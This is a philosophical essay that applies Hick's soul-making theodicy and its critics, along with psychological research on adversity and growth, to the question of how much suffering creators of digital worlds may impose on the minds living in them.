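The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume suggested that God could leave the laws of nature alone and secretly prevent only the exceptional disasters. Hick replied that evils are exceptional only in comparison with other evils. If God had prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, people would complain about the bombing of Rotterdam instead. Hick saw no point at which God could stop removing evils before creating a paradise with almost no human freedom or responsibility.

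Edward Madden and Peter Hare, early critics of the book, called this a slippery slope. According to Kraay, they argued that God could calculate the effect of removing each evil and stop at the point where soul-making worked best. People would still suffer and complain, but there would then be an explanation to give them. Kraay notes that the objection assumes an exact minimum of necessary evil, and philosophers dispute whether there is one.

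A digital creator can be at fault for imposing too much hardship even without an exact minimum for how much is needed. A doctor may not know the precise dose at which a drug becomes harmful, but still knows that ten times the normal dose is too much. The creator also isn't excused because the inhabitants would still complain about a milder world. People in a world without Hitler might well call Mussolini the worst man in history, but they would be better off than we were.

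Brian Earp (2024), in *God and the Problem of Evil*, compares three playrooms that a loving parent might prepare. One has padded walls, endless ice cream and a television. Another has ordinary toys, including a ball and a bat, which the children could use to hurt each other. In the third, the parent occasionally poisons the food, and a child falls very ill or dies. Earp agrees with Hick that the padded room is a bad place to grow up, but thinks the room with the bat would have been enough. Lightning, cancer and earthquakes make our world more like the room with the poison.

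In a 1968 book, Madden and Hare argued that soul-making could not account for insanity, brainwashing or the landslides that killed many people in Peru. Hick replied that he had never claimed that each of these evils was necessary, only that people need some real dangers to grow. He added that any set of dangers would look arbitrary and excessive to the people living with it.

That last remark is probably true of the inhabitants, but it doesn't help their creators much, because the creators can compare several designs from the outside.

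G. Stanley Kane doubted that moral growth needs real dangers. He suggested that people could learn patience and courage by helping a spouse finish a doctoral thesis, as well as by nursing a sick child. They could learn to cooperate by trying to win a sporting contest, as well as by rescuing a flooded city. Hick replied that these examples get their seriousness from the harsher world around them. The thesis matters because the student may otherwise be unemployed or stuck in dull work, in an economy that exists to hold off hunger. Nearly all physical sports, from football to archery, carry some risk of serious injury or death.

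Hick's reply makes it plausible that people need something to lose, but not that they need to risk starving. A couple might work just as hard on the thesis if failure meant only disappointment and a worse job. Hick also says that in most sports the danger stays in the background. If a remote possibility of injury is enough to make football a test of courage, a creator has no reason to make injuries common.

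### A world where all suffering makes sense

Hick rejected two traditional explanations of destructive suffering: that everyone who suffers is being punished, and that fallen angels cause disease and earthquakes. He had no theory to replace them, so he appealed to mystery. But he also thought the mystery does some good, and he used an imagined world to explain how.

Hick imagines a world that has danger and pain but no suffering that seems senseless. Whenever someone suffers, everyone can see that the sufferer deserves it or is learning from it. Hick thinks compassion would fade there. We feel no call to rescue a criminal from a just punishment, or a patient from a painful treatment that will work, and every sufferer in the imagined world would resemble one or the other. In our world, people respond to earthquakes and mining disasters with great generosity because the victims have done nothing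 to deserve them and gain nothing from them.

Hick adds that nobody in such a world would do what is right simply because it is right. If virtue promptly brought happiness and wickedness promptly brought misery, people would always have a selfish reason to behave well. But this argument doesn't fit the world he describes. Suffering that trains people could fall on the good as often as on the wicked, since good people also have things to learn. Only quick and visible rewards would create that selfish reason, and a creator could leave out senseless suffering without introducing them.

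In *The Loving God*, Roland Puccetti (1967) made an early attack on the appeal to mystery. He thought that no defence of a loving God had withstood the sceptics. Hick (1968), in *God, Evil and Mystery*, complained that Puccetti had summarised the rest of the theory accurately but had left out an essential part of this appeal. In his own book, Hick not only admits that we cannot see a reason for much suffering but also says that it is good for us not to see one, so a critic has to answer both claims.

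Madden and Hare argued against Hick's claim that compassion depends on senseless suffering. Kraay reports their example of childbirth, whose pain arouses sympathy even in people who believe it is necessary for a greater good. Madden and Hare also thought that far less senseless suffering than there is now would be enough to keep compassion alive, and that senseless suffering causes massive resentment, which probably does more harm than the compassion does good. Kraay finds the childbirth example convincing, but points out that a follower of Hick could claim that without senseless suffering compassion would weaken rather than disappear. The point about resentment needs more support than Madden and Hare gave it.

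Kraay also objects that Hick gives no reason to think people would find out if God prevented all pointless suffering. Compassion declines in Hick's imagined world because people there know, or have reason to believe, that all suffering is deserved or useful. If they didn't realise this, they would go on helping each other as before.

Rowe accepted more of the argument than Madden and Hare did. He agreed that soul-making is possible only if people can't rule out excessive evil. But he thought it obvious that there is far more evil than this uncertainty requires.

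The community that runs a digital world could use part of Hick's defence. It might find that the inhabitants are more generous when they can see no reason for one another's misfortunes, and decide to keep its reasons from them. That would not entitle it to keep them from an enforcer, because the inhabitants' compassion depends on what they believe, which an outsider's knowledge doesn't change. If the community tells the enforcer that its reasons are a mystery, it is admitting that it doesn't know of any.

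Rowe's point about quantity also applies. If one thousand senseless deaths a year would keep the inhabitants as compassionate as ten thousand do, then nine thousand of the deaths are unnecessary, even if Hick is right about mystery. The creators might not need real victims either, since they could stage disasters whose apparent victims feel nothing. This would deceive the whole population, but it would spare the people who would otherwise have died.

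### A life after death

Hick admitted that, as far as anyone can see, soul-making fails in our world at least as often as it succeeds, so he needed an answer for the people it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one answer, that God offers opportunities for growth without guaranteeing that people will take them, so those who become bitter have themselves to blame. This is harsh even for adults, since some troubles would overwhelm almost anyone, and it doesn't work for small children who die before they have any such opportunity. Earp considers whether the human species might benefit as each generation learns from the last, but Hick had ruled this out by treating soul-making as a process within each individual life.

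Hick therefore relied on life after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), an extract from the same book, he argues that everyone will eventually share in "an infinite good that would render worth while any finite suffering" on the way to it. Hick's heaven is an unlimited common good, not compensation for what each person endured. If it were compensation, those who had suffered most would get the most, and nobody would get an infinite amount, because nobody's injuries are infinite. Heaven also has to include everyone, because if some lives were ultimately wasted, God would be either less than perfectly loving or less than fully in control.

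Hick uses a comparison from the philosopher William James to explain how God could be sure of winning everyone over even though people are free. A novice playing chess against a world master chooses every move freely, but the master will still win. Hick prefers to think of God as a therapist who understands each patient perfectly and has unlimited time. The treatment may take several further lives. God could make people perfect at the moment of death, but Hick doubts that the resulting perfect being would be the same person, and says that all their earlier moral effort would have been useless.

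On Hick's account, God may re-create people after they die. A digital creator might be able to do something similar by saving a dying inhabitant's mind and running it again in a kinder world. The restored mind might be only a copy, though a similar doubt applies to the people Hick's God re-creates. What follows assumes that the restored mind is the same person.

The second life would still be finite, so its creators would have to estimate how bad the earlier suffering was. Hick can skip this step because an infinite good outweighs any finite evil. If a slow death has a value of −1,000 and each year of the new life is worth +1, the creators must keep that mind running for a thousand years to make up for the death. They can promise to do so, but they may run out of money or lose interest, and their successors may not honour the promise. They also lack the unlimited time and perfect understanding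 that made Hick confident God would succeed.

A more basic problem is that even an eternal afterlife, if the creators could offer one, might outweigh an evil without making it necessary. Suppose a two-year-old dies of digital meningitis and grows up happily in the second world. If a person can mature there without having had meningitis, the child could have started there. The better the second world is at forming character, the harder it is to explain why the creators put anyone through the first. Hick could reply that the struggles of this life begin a process that the next one completes. This is plausible for an adult who has learned something here, but an infant who dies in pain has hardly begun that process.

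Hick also worried that, although physical pain fades, the memory of great misery might spoil the happiness of heaven. He thought that mutual forgiveness might change how people saw their past, or that the journey to heaven might be so long that they forgot their earthly lives. The creators of a digital world might delete the memories. This could make the second life happier, but the suffering would still have happened, and whatever the person had learned from it would have to survive the deletion.

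### Whether anyone should want progress

Madden and Hare also objected that if hardship makes people better, perhaps we should leave it alone. Hick replied that we are here to fight evil and that we grow by overcoming it, so his theory gives us no reason to leave hardship alone.

In *Soul-making and social progress*, Hemmingsen (2019) argues that this does not solve Hick's problem. A society with very little crime or disease would offer fewer occasions for courage and sacrifice. Hick would then have to say that progress is desirable only up to a point, which Hemmingsen thinks counts against the theory. If instead people could have earned just as much virtue with less suffering, God should have started them in the better society.

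Progress might instead mean having more virtuous people. Hemmingsen imagines a scale from 0, complete moral immaturity, to 100, moral perfection. People born into a good society might start at 20. If earned virtue is valuable because of how far someone has progressed, the virtue of people who start at 20 is worth less, and Hick should regret the good society. If any amount of progress is enough, God could have started everyone at 99 and spared them nearly all the struggle.

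Or perhaps everyone starts at 0 and people in a good society climb faster, because it protects them from troubles that would crush them and leaves those that help them grow. But Hick said compassion would wither in a world much like that, and it would presumably do so whether God or humans had arranged it. Hick could say that trying to build such a society improves us, even if its later members are worse off for it. Hemmingsen answers that we could hardly become better people by sacrificing our descendants' moral growth to our own. Hick also can't rely on natural disasters to supply enough hardship, because he would then have a reason to oppose curing diseases.

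These arguments are strongest against someone who thinks the present amount of suffering is about right. They are weaker if a hardship can serve its purpose and then end. For example, researchers may learn persistence by fighting a disease, and once they have cured it, nobody needs it any more. A creator who defends a plague this way has to let the inhabitants end it. If the creator spoils the vaccine, or sends a new plague whenever the old one disappears, they must think the inhabitants always need a plague, and Hemmingsen's conclusion applies fully.

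Defenders of soul-making might also claim that ordinary duties to relieve suffering do not bind the maker of a world. Clement Dore, one such philosopher, suggested that God is exempt because God, unlike us, can greatly change the total amount of suffering and of virtuous responses to it. Leslie Allan (2015), in *The Soul-Making Theodicy*, objects with the case of a biologist who could release a gas that would cause severe genetic malformations in countless future generations. The gas would also produce a vast amount of courage and devotion. Nobody thinks the size of the effect excuses the biologist, and most of us think it makes releasing the gas worse. A digital creator's power over billions of inhabitants should count in the same way.

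Allan also discusses a world in which God permits only the suffering that people will respond to virtuously. Dore objected that nobody in it could choose freely, since God would have removed every occasion on which they were going to choose badly. Allan replies that removing those occasions does not force anyone's choice on the occasions that remain. If he is right, a good creator would try to screen out hardships that will only break people.

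In practice, it is hard for creators to know which hardships would break people. They could run the world and watch, but they would learn the answer only after someone had broken. Rewinding the world would remove the memory and the later consequences, but the suffering would still have happened. Creators need evidence gathered without breaking the minds they mean to protect, and at present the only large body of evidence about hardship and growth comes from humans.

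### What happens to people after hardship

Hick wrote that nobody can know how often calamity improves people. Psychologists have since tried to measure it. The best-known result in favour of hardship comes from a 2010 study by Mark Seery and colleagues, who compared lifetime adversity with current state of mind in 2,398 members of the public, reached by dialling random telephone numbers. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of research on humans and other animals, summarises the results. People with some adversity reported less distress, fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more satisfaction with life than people with none. Recent misfortunes also affected them least. People with a great deal of adversity, at about the 87th percentile, did worse than those with a moderate amount.

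In these results, distress is lowest somewhere in the middle range of past adversity and rises toward either end. Seery and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the laboratory. They had volunteers put a hand in very cold water. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, a paper on trauma and memory, reports that those with moderate past adversity rated the pain as less intense and dwelt less on how awful it was. Their hearts and circulation also responded better to a stressful intelligence test.

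Other researchers have looked for the U and not found it. *Introducing two types of psychological resilience* reports that people who had been through more stressful events had more symptoms of anxiety and depression (a correlation of 0.33) and less satisfaction with life (a correlation of −0.31), and that a curve fitted the data no better than a straight line. The straight line accounts for about a tenth of the variation in each outcome, so many people did better or worse than their history would suggest.

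*Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* tested the hypothesis that moderate adversity has a "steeling effect", making people more likely to see life as understandable, manageable and meaningful. It found no such effect. The paper cites another study that did find a curved relationship, for adversity early in life, and suggests that the results may differ because the studies measured adversity differently. For chronic stress, its results agree with an earlier study's finding that more stress simply goes with lower well-being. It adds that long periods of stress often make people more sensitive to later stress. If so, creators who want to toughen the inhabitants of their digital worlds would have a better case for a week of hardship than for a ten-year famine.

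Another study followed a cohort from northern Sweden for much longer. *Prevailing over Adversity* reports that those who had faced more social and material adversity as adolescents rated their own health as poorer in midlife. Of the hardships in the researchers' index, parental illness, crowded housing and parental unemployment contributed most. These are ordinary troubles, much milder than Hick's earthquakes, but they still seem to have affected people's health decades later.

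#### Feeling that one has grown

Many people say that a disaster changed them for the better, and some are surely right. But such reports are hard to trust, because we remember our former selves badly and have good reasons to find something worthwhile in what we have endured. Patricia Frazier and colleagues tested these reports in their 2009 paper *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*. They had students complete psychological measures twice, then picked out 122 who had been through a very distressing event in between. This let them compare how much each student claimed to have grown with how much the student's scores had changed.

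Students' belief that they had grown was mostly unrelated to the change in their scores. Those who believed they had grown more had also become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved had become less distressed. Students who believed they had grown also tended to look for the good side of bad events, which may be a way of coping with trauma rather than a result of having gained from it. If the same is true in a digital world, its creators cannot defend a famine by quoting grateful survivors. They would need to have measured the inhabitants' characters before the famine.

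*Measuring Resilience in Adult Women Using the 10-Items Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale (CD-RISC)* shows how hard it is to interpret results based on people's descriptions of themselves. The researchers divided women into three groups by self-reported resilience. Of the women who had ever suddenly lost someone close to them, 46.8 per cent were in the most resilient group and 11.4 per cent in the least resilient. Bereavement may have strengthened them, but the researchers also suggest that a past trauma changes how people judge their own resilience, since a woman who has survived a terrible loss may find her present troubles small. Women with breast cancer, a more recent and more personal trauma, were no more likely to be in the most resilient group than women with no trauma.

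#### Growth after good events

Even real growth after a disaster would not show that anyone needed the disaster to grow. In *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (2019), Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann combined 122 studies that followed people over time, with close to 100,000 participants in all, and compared how people changed after bad events and after good ones. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of control over their lives tended to improve after both. The researchers found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect, and no real growth in meaning or spirituality.

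Many of the studies with a control group found similar changes in people who had not experienced the event, so some of the improvement may come from growing older or from other things in people's lives. This counts against the idea that suffering has a special power to improve people. It doesn't show that good events can teach everything that bad ones can, because self-esteem and good relationships are not the same as courage or willingness to make sacrifices, the qualities Hick cared about most.

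The same limitation is more serious in the studies of resilience. Someone can become calmer under stress and more satisfied with life without becoming any kinder, and even a torturer might be very resilient. Results like Seery's therefore support the claim that some adversity helps people cope, but a creator who wants to claim more needs evidence about how people treat one another.

#### Why the evidence is hard to apply

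Researchers don't assign people at random to bereavement or poverty, so they have to compare people whose lives already differed in other ways. *Cumulative life course adversity, mental health, and cognition in the UK biobank* notes that different adversities often occur together, that adversity at one stage of life tends to be followed by more at the next, and that early events change how the brain responds to later ones. If people with a moderate amount of adversity do best, the adversity may have helped them, but they may also have had more friends, and so more people to lose, while some of those who reported no adversity may have led isolated lives.

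Support matters too, but it may help least when hardship is greatest. *Childhood Family Support as a Protective Factor for Adult Mental Health* found that adults who remembered more family support in childhood had less distress, but the link appeared weaker among those who had faced a lot of adversity. A creator therefore cannot assume that a loving family will make any hardship safe.

Surveys also leave out the people whom hardship has harmed most. Suppose a disaster strikes 100 people. Ten die, twenty are too ill or distressed to answer questions, and fifty of the other seventy say that they have grown. The survey will show growth in 71 per cent of respondents, although only half of the original group reported any. The people whose suffering Hick found hardest to explain, such as the child with meningitis and the woman with severe brain damage, are therefore largely missing from the evidence.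 The creators of a digital world could collect better evidence, because they could keep a record of every inhabitant, including the dead.

The creators of a digital world could also run controlled experiments that would be unthinkable with human beings, such as giving one population a famine and another none. But the famine would itself be a hardship they had designed, and if it didn't build character, they would have starved people to find out that doing so was unjustified.

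These findings also may not fully carry over to digital minds. Humans respond to stress with bodies that evolved to do so, and they forget, sleep and grieve in particular ways. A created mind might remember every moment of a famine as sharply as on the first day, or recover within an hour. Creators who closely copied humans would have some reason to expect human results, which are mixed. For any other kind of mind, creators could not learn from the human studies how much hardship is moderate, or whether any amount would help. In a world with a billion inhabitants, a hardship that broke only one in a thousand would break a million.

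## Which goods can justify hardship, and for whom

A creator who knew exactly how every hardship would affect every inhabitant would still have to decide which effects were worth having. Suppose the communities agree on a necessity test, which permits suffering only if there is no gentler way to achieve a qualifying good. The test forbids almost nothing until they specify which goods qualify, because a community that can choose its own good can choose one that requires whatever hardship it wants to allow.

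### Goods defined by their cost

Suppose a digital world contains torture chambers, and an enforcer suggests that its inhabitants could learn courage by climbing mountains instead. The creators reply that they want the inhabitants to triumph over real agony, not to learn courage in general. They are right that nobody can triumph over real agony without first being in it, and no better design could change that. A creator could defend plagues in the same way, by valuing the survival of plagues.

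The good must still outweigh the suffering, which is one of the standard conditions for a theodicy listed in Skrzypek's *A Superior Non-Identity Theodicy*. But the creators will have their own view of how much a triumph is worth, and an enforcer would find it hard to prove them wrong.

Philosophers of religion have made a subtler version of this move. Alvin Plantinga defines moral goodness as goodness brought about by agents who are free to do right or wrong, with nothing determining which they choose. A world therefore needs that kind of freedom to contain moral goodness. Laura Ekstrom (2021), in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom*, replies that this is true only because of the definition. She argues that kindness, love, knowledge and beauty could exist without such freedom, so its defenders have to explain what it adds to them that justifies the suffering it allows.

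An enforcer could generalise Ekstrom's reply by requiring creators to describe the good without mentioning the hardship. "Triumph over real agony" would have to become courage, or pride in doing something difficult, and the enforcer could then ask whether these require torture. But some genuine goods can't be described this way. People can't forgive unless someone has wronged them, or feel compassion unless someone is in trouble. Hick's earned virtue includes a history of moral effort, so the rule would exclude it without considering whether that history is valuable. The rule is also easy to evade, since a creator can hide the hardship in a phrase like "the wisdom of veterans".

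It would be better to let creators count a hardship as part of a good, provided they explain what the hardship contributes and why a smaller one would not do. Virtue as Hick describes it requires temptation and effort, but not torture. In *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy*, Ron (2026) adopts an eighteenth-century rabbi's idea that God wanted creatures to take part in creating the world. Taking part requires an unfinished world, but creators could leave bridges and music for the inhabitants to make, rather than anaesthetics.

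Another way to block the trick is to admit only goods that people with other values can recognise. *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes such a list from the philosopher Bernard Gert. For Gert, evils are things it would be crazy to want without a special reason, such as death, pain and loss of freedom, because they interfere with whatever else we want to do. Goods such as health, knowledge and liberty help with almost any purpose. On this view, a cure discovered during an epidemic would count towards justifying the epidemic, but a new style of funeral song would not.

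Some of Hick's character-building might also qualify. *Punishment as Moral Fortification and Non-Consensual Neurointerventions* argues that everyone has an interest in developing their moral powers, because cooperation requires them, and that a state can support that development without adopting one view of the good life. But this argument supports only as much character-building as cooperation requires, which is much less than Hick wanted.

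A list of generally useful things also leaves out religious devotion, tragic poetry and friendship valued for its own sake. Created minds might care about things that no human has thought of. Relaxing the rule to require only that outsiders understand why someone values a good would admit nearly everything. An atheist can understand why a nun prays, but outsiders can also understand why a warrior values triumph over agony. Even the stricter list is too broad in one respect, because it includes wealth, which a creator could obtain by charging people to watch torture.

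### Whose good it has to be

The people in the chamber get nothing from the ticket sales. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Kraay 2007) sorts theodicies by whether the good is mainly for the sufferer, or "patient-centred". Soul-making is patient-centred because the sufferer is supposed to grow, but the free-will theodicy is not, because the victim of a crime gains nothing from the criminal's freedom. Both categories also include reasons that nobody has proposed, and even reasons that nobody could know. A believer can hope that God has such a reason, but someone who wants permission to create a digital world with hardship in it has to state the reason for that hardship.

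The reasons that creators might propose fit into Kraay's scheme as follows.

| Reason for the hardship | Who mainly benefits | Patient-centred? |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants grow by facing it | The sufferer | Yes |
| Inhabitants are free to harm one another | Whoever uses the freedom | No |
| Researchers learn from it | People outside the world | No |
| Spectators enjoy the drama | The spectators | No |
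| Users get to be heroes | The users | No |

Kraay reports that believers and unbelievers typically agree that benefits to others could not be God's whole reason for permitting someone's suffering. The usual explanation is that this would treat the sufferer merely as a means. Ron (2025), in *How reincarnations can resolve moral issues for non-sufferer-focused theodicies*, adds a concern about the life-ruining evils that Marilyn Adams calls horrendous. Some philosophers think God must defeat such an evil, not just outweigh it, by giving the victim a much greater good that could not have come about without it. Creators who retire their gladiators to a beach have compensated them but have not defeated the horror, because the gladiators could have had the beach without ever fighting.

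The requirement that the sufferer benefit has a weak form, in which some benefit is enough, and a strong one. Skrzypek considers a child who dies painfully of cancer after getting the chance to practise some minor virtue. She has gained something, and other people may have gained a lot, but her benefit is plainly too small to justify her suffering. The strong form requires the sufferer to gain more from her suffering than anyone else does.

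Hardship may bring a large benefit that the sufferer never wanted. In *Suffering, the Problem of Evil, & the Desires of the Heart*, Stump (2018) points out that theodicies usually count only what makes a person's life flourish, but people also set their hearts on particular things and people. Coretta Scott King's life was admirable by any ordinary measure, but her husband's assassination was still heartbreaking. Similarly, a mother in a digital world who grows wise after her daughter's death may say that she would rather have her daughter. Creators who count only her wisdom ignore her own view of what she lost.

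Worlds run for spectators fail the requirement most clearly. Their creators could reply, following Richard Swinburne, that being of use to others is itself a great good for the sufferer. Ekstrom finds this morally abhorrent when applied to victims of torture and slavery. Accepting this reply would also make the requirement useless, because anyone whose pain entertained an audience would count as having benefited from it.

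Research is a harder case. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) suggests adapting three principles of animal research: use other methods where possible, use fewer animals, and reduce their distress. These principles limit suffering without requiring that the animals benefit. A study of epidemics in digital villages could follow all three even if only people outside the digital world benefited. But if the villagers are psychologically like humans, the better comparison is with human patients, and a doctor may not infect one patient to find a cure for others.

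Users who enter a digital world to be heroes need someone to rescue. For example, the world's creators may have made a woman that morning so that a user could save her from a burning house.

Applied strictly, however, the requirement would forbid things that decent societies do. A quarantine makes a sick traveller miserable to protect other people, and a court may make a reluctant witness relive a crime. Philosophers who think benefits to others can justify suffering usually add conditions, such as compensation, a good life overall, or consent. *In Answer to the Pauline Principle* argues that victims of significant evils may reasonably consent to their suffering. That defence is weaker for created minds, because their creators may have designed them to agree. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry that people will be tempted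 to build minds that gladly sacrifice themselves for their makers.

Crummett proposed judging the general policy instead of each instance. The traveller loses two weeks in quarantine but may still be better off in a country that has quarantines. Suppose that leaving inhabitants to fight their own fires gives each of 100 people a benefit of 10, in skill and trust, and that one of them suffers burns with a value of −200. The total is +800, but the burned person ends at −190. Ron suggests that reincarnation could solve this kind of problem. If everyone lived 100 such lives and suffered the burns in one of them, each would end at +800. The creator of a digital world might be able to arrange that, though it would have to distribute the burns deliberately, and a mind that remembers nothing of its other lives may not be the same person.

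It seems reasonable to require that a policy leave each created mind better off than it would have been without the policy. This standard allows the quarantine and forbids the arena. But creators can try to meet it by arguing that the mind would not have existed without the policy.

### Existence as the benefit

The argument relies on the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Non-Identity Theodicy* (2017), Vitale illustrates it with a woman's choice of a father for her child. If she had chosen another man, she would have had a different child or none, so it is hard to see how her choice could have wronged the child she had.

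Suppose a harsh digital world contains Ada, whose life is hard but worth living. A mild world would have contained Ben instead, and his life would have been better than hers. Choosing the harsh world seems wrong, even though Ada can't complain that the creators should have chosen the mild one for her sake, because she would not have been in it.

How much hardship this excuses depends on what makes Ada the person she is. According to origin essentialism, a person could not have begun to exist in different circumstances, such as with different parents. Almost any change in her ancestors' lives would have prevented Ada's conception, so every earlier plague was necessary for her to exist. But her existence doesn't benefit the people who died in the plagues, and Skrzypek objects that the argument treats their suffering as a means to producing someone else. The argument also can't explain the suffering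 of the last generation, who have no descendants.

Skrzypek therefore prefers superessentialism, the view that every event in a person's life is essential to her. On this view, if Ada had not broken her arm at six, someone else would have lived a very similar life. The broken arm benefits Ada herself, because she could not have existed without it.

Superessentialism holds that a person could not have existed if anything in her life had been different. If an enforcer accepted this, a necessity test would permit every hardship in any life worth living. Creators who tortured Ada for an hour because they were bored could say that the hour was a condition of her existence. Superessentialism also makes it hard to explain what is good about helping people. A doctor who sets Ada's arm has not made things better for her than they would otherwise have been, since Ada could not have existed with the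 arm unset.

Origin essentialism is more plausible, but it gives digital creators less of an excuse than it gives God or human parents. They could save Ada's initial state and start it in the mild world. She would be Ada in either world, unless the exact time and place of her beginning are essential too. Children born inside a world are a harder case, because the creators may not know who will be born until they run its history. But if they don't, they can't claim to have designed a plague out of love for those children, whereas Skrzypek can say that God loves particular people for their own sake before creating them.

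If Ada's hardships are part of what makes her Ada, then "Ada's existence", like "triumph over real agony", describes a good that requires hardship. An enforcer can ask for a description that leaves the hardship out, such as "people living good lives", and the mild world provides that good with less suffering. Asking for this means accepting that creators can act wrongly without making anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Many people find that hard to accept, but rejecting it means permitting everything.

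Ada also has claims on her creators once she exists. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a couple with a happy son. On his ninth birthday, they decide that they would rather spend their money on a boat than on raising him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen. His good years don't entitle them to do this. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that giving someone life doesn't give a creator the right to take it back, and that anyone running a simulated world probably has a god's obligation to make sure its minds don't suffer needlessly.

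In *Sixteen Contributors* (2021), the philosopher James Sterba argues that God's obligations to people begin only after creation, and that making people whose lives are worth having harms no one. If he is right, creators may build in a hardship that nobody could remove later. Ekstrom objects that a creator, unlike a government, decides what people will be like, and so should answer for the design.

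### Sterba's three requirements

Sterba starts from the Pauline principle, named after St Paul, that we should never do evil so that good may come of it. He allows exceptions to the general principle, and mentions evils that are trivial, easily reparable or the only way to prevent far greater harm to innocent people. But Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), derives three requirements from it that he thinks have no exceptions. They concern the "significant and especially horrendous evil consequences of immoral actions":

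1. Prevent these consequences, rather than permit them, when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights. This protection is itself something to which people have a right.
2. Do not permit them simply to provide other rational beings with goods that those beings would morally prefer not to have.
3. Do not permit them, in violation of someone's rights, in order to provide goods to which people have no right, when there are countless morally unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

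Sterba sets parallel requirements for natural evils. The distinction between moral and natural evils matters less in a digital world, where someone may have chosen to include a storm.

A gladiatorial arena breaks Requirement III, since nobody has a right to that entertainment and there are countless other ways to entertain people. Requirement II covers goods that depend on wrongdoing. Sterba's example is the opportunity to console a rape victim. Anyone decent enough to value that opportunity would rather the rape had not happened. This reasoning treats forgiveness and compassion as good responses to a wrong that don't justify allowing it, which is better than refusing to count them as goods.

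Some people who have suffered do not wish their suffering had been prevented. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, whom one of Sterba's critics quotes, wrote, "Bless you prison, bless you for being in my life". John Hull, whose memoir Stump discusses, came to accept his blindness as a gift but said he would not wish it on anybody. Someone can be grateful for what a hardship taught them without giving others permission to impose it.

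Sterba supports the requirements by comparing God with an ideally just and powerful state, which tolerates minor wrongs but prevents serious assaults when it can, because the victims' freedom matters too. William Hasker, in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil* (2020), thinks the comparison is weak. God might be mainly concerned with people's moral and spiritual development, but a secular state is not, and we would never trust a human government with anything like God's power. Sterba can start with a government he admires and add whatever powers he likes, so Hasker concludes that the comparison is only a way of "expounding the theorist's own preferences".

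Hasker also argues that Requirement I would entitle a defeated dictator to rescue from an angry mob. Sterba answers that the dictator has no right to escape a just punishment. Hasker replies that we would then have to establish each sufferer's right to protection before applying the requirement, which would make the requirement nearly useless. This is less of a problem for created minds, since a newborn inhabitant has done nothing to lose that right.

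Hasker and Sterba's dispute over how much God should prevent is more troublesome for an enforcer. Hasker says that a God who always stopped serious harm would be running a "moral kindergarten". Sterba describes a kidnapped boy whom God saves from being killed but not from being terrified, so that bystanders still have a reason to act. Sterba first said that the boy's terror was not a significant evil. In *Sixteen Contributors*, he calls it significant but not horrendous. Since Sterba himself changed his mind about how serious the terror is, enforcers will disagree about it too. *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* (2021) argues that Sterba's principles, applied consistently, would require God to remove every evil.

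The comparison with a state fits an enforcer better than it fits God. An enforcer's job is to protect created minds, not to perfect them, so Hasker's point about different purposes mostly doesn't apply. An enforcer also has to deal with communities as it finds them, as a government does. But Hasker's point about power becomes stronger, because power might corrupt a superintelligent enforcer, a risk he grants nobody need fear with God.

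A similar worry arises in a debate about an imaginary "God Machine" that makes gravely immoral acts impossible. Persson and Savulescu, in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, compare it with the laws people accept under a social contract, though they admit it goes further, because people can break laws. John Harris, in *Moral Blindness*, objects that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong. An enforcer that only stopped creators from building torture chambers would leave the inhabitants' choices alone. But Harris also asks how anyone could challenge or review the machine's decisions, and anyone proposing an enforcer would need to answer that question too.

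Hasker's complaint about preferences also remains partly valid. Even if the enforcer is a just state, it must still decide which goods to recognise, and some communities would reject any list it adopted.

### Communities that would reject the list

Some communities prize struggle for its own sake, and they can fairly say that a list of goods made up of health, knowledge and liberty favours people who want comfortable lives with many options. Stump describes a "stern-minded" strand of Christianity that regards union with God as so great a good that losing anything else hardly matters. The early Christian writer Cassian admiringly tells the story of Patermutus, who entered a monastery with his eight-year-old son. To test the father's devotion, the monks beat the boy without provocation and finally ordered Patermutus to throw him into the Nile. He obeyed, and monks waiting by the bank caught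 the child.

Patermutus had chosen the monastery and could perhaps give up his own happiness for God, but his son hadn't chosen it. A created mind is in the son's position, even if its creators sincerely believe they are offering it the greatest good. A mind brought up in comfort didn't choose its upbringing either, but it can still choose a harsh life as an adult, whereas nobody can give a beaten child a different childhood.

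Other communities hold that no good can outweigh severe suffering. They can point out that someone in agony may be willing to give up any future pleasure to make it stop, and that other people's happiness does nothing to relieve it. They would still permit an amputation that prevented worse agony, but not a torture that made a billion people wise. On a strict version of this view, nobody should start a large world of humanlike minds, because at least one of them would almost certainly suffer terribly. Having children would also be hard to justify. Critics treat these conclusions as reasons to reject the view, while some of its supporters accept them.

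No list of justifying goods will satisfy both those who prize struggle and those who think nothing outweighs severe suffering. Both groups could still reject the arena, since people who prize triumph over agony need not want tourists to watch it. They might also agree that informed adults may undergo hardship for goods that only their own tradition recognises, but that creators may impose hardship only for more widely recognised goods. Those who prize struggle would lose something, because a love of hardship may have to start in childhood. Those who think nothing outweighs severe suffering would still object whenever creators imposed agony for the sake of knowledge or liberty.

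## When a good requires suffering, and when a gentler route exists

People who agree that courage or knowledge can justify hardship may still disagree about whether either one requires it. A creator who says that a good requires suffering could mean any of four things:

- Logic rules out having the good without the suffering. Nobody can forgive a wrong that never happened.
- The laws of the digital world rule it out. Farmers there can't grow wheat without losing some of it to frost.
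- The creators don't know how to do it. They may be unable to build a mind that learns to avoid fire unless fire hurts it.
- The creators can't afford it. They could catch every serious illness early, but not with the computers they have.

Only logic would limit an omnipotent God, and no advance in engineering will change what logic rules out. Appeals to logical necessity are easy to misuse, because a creator can define almost any good so that it includes the hardship.

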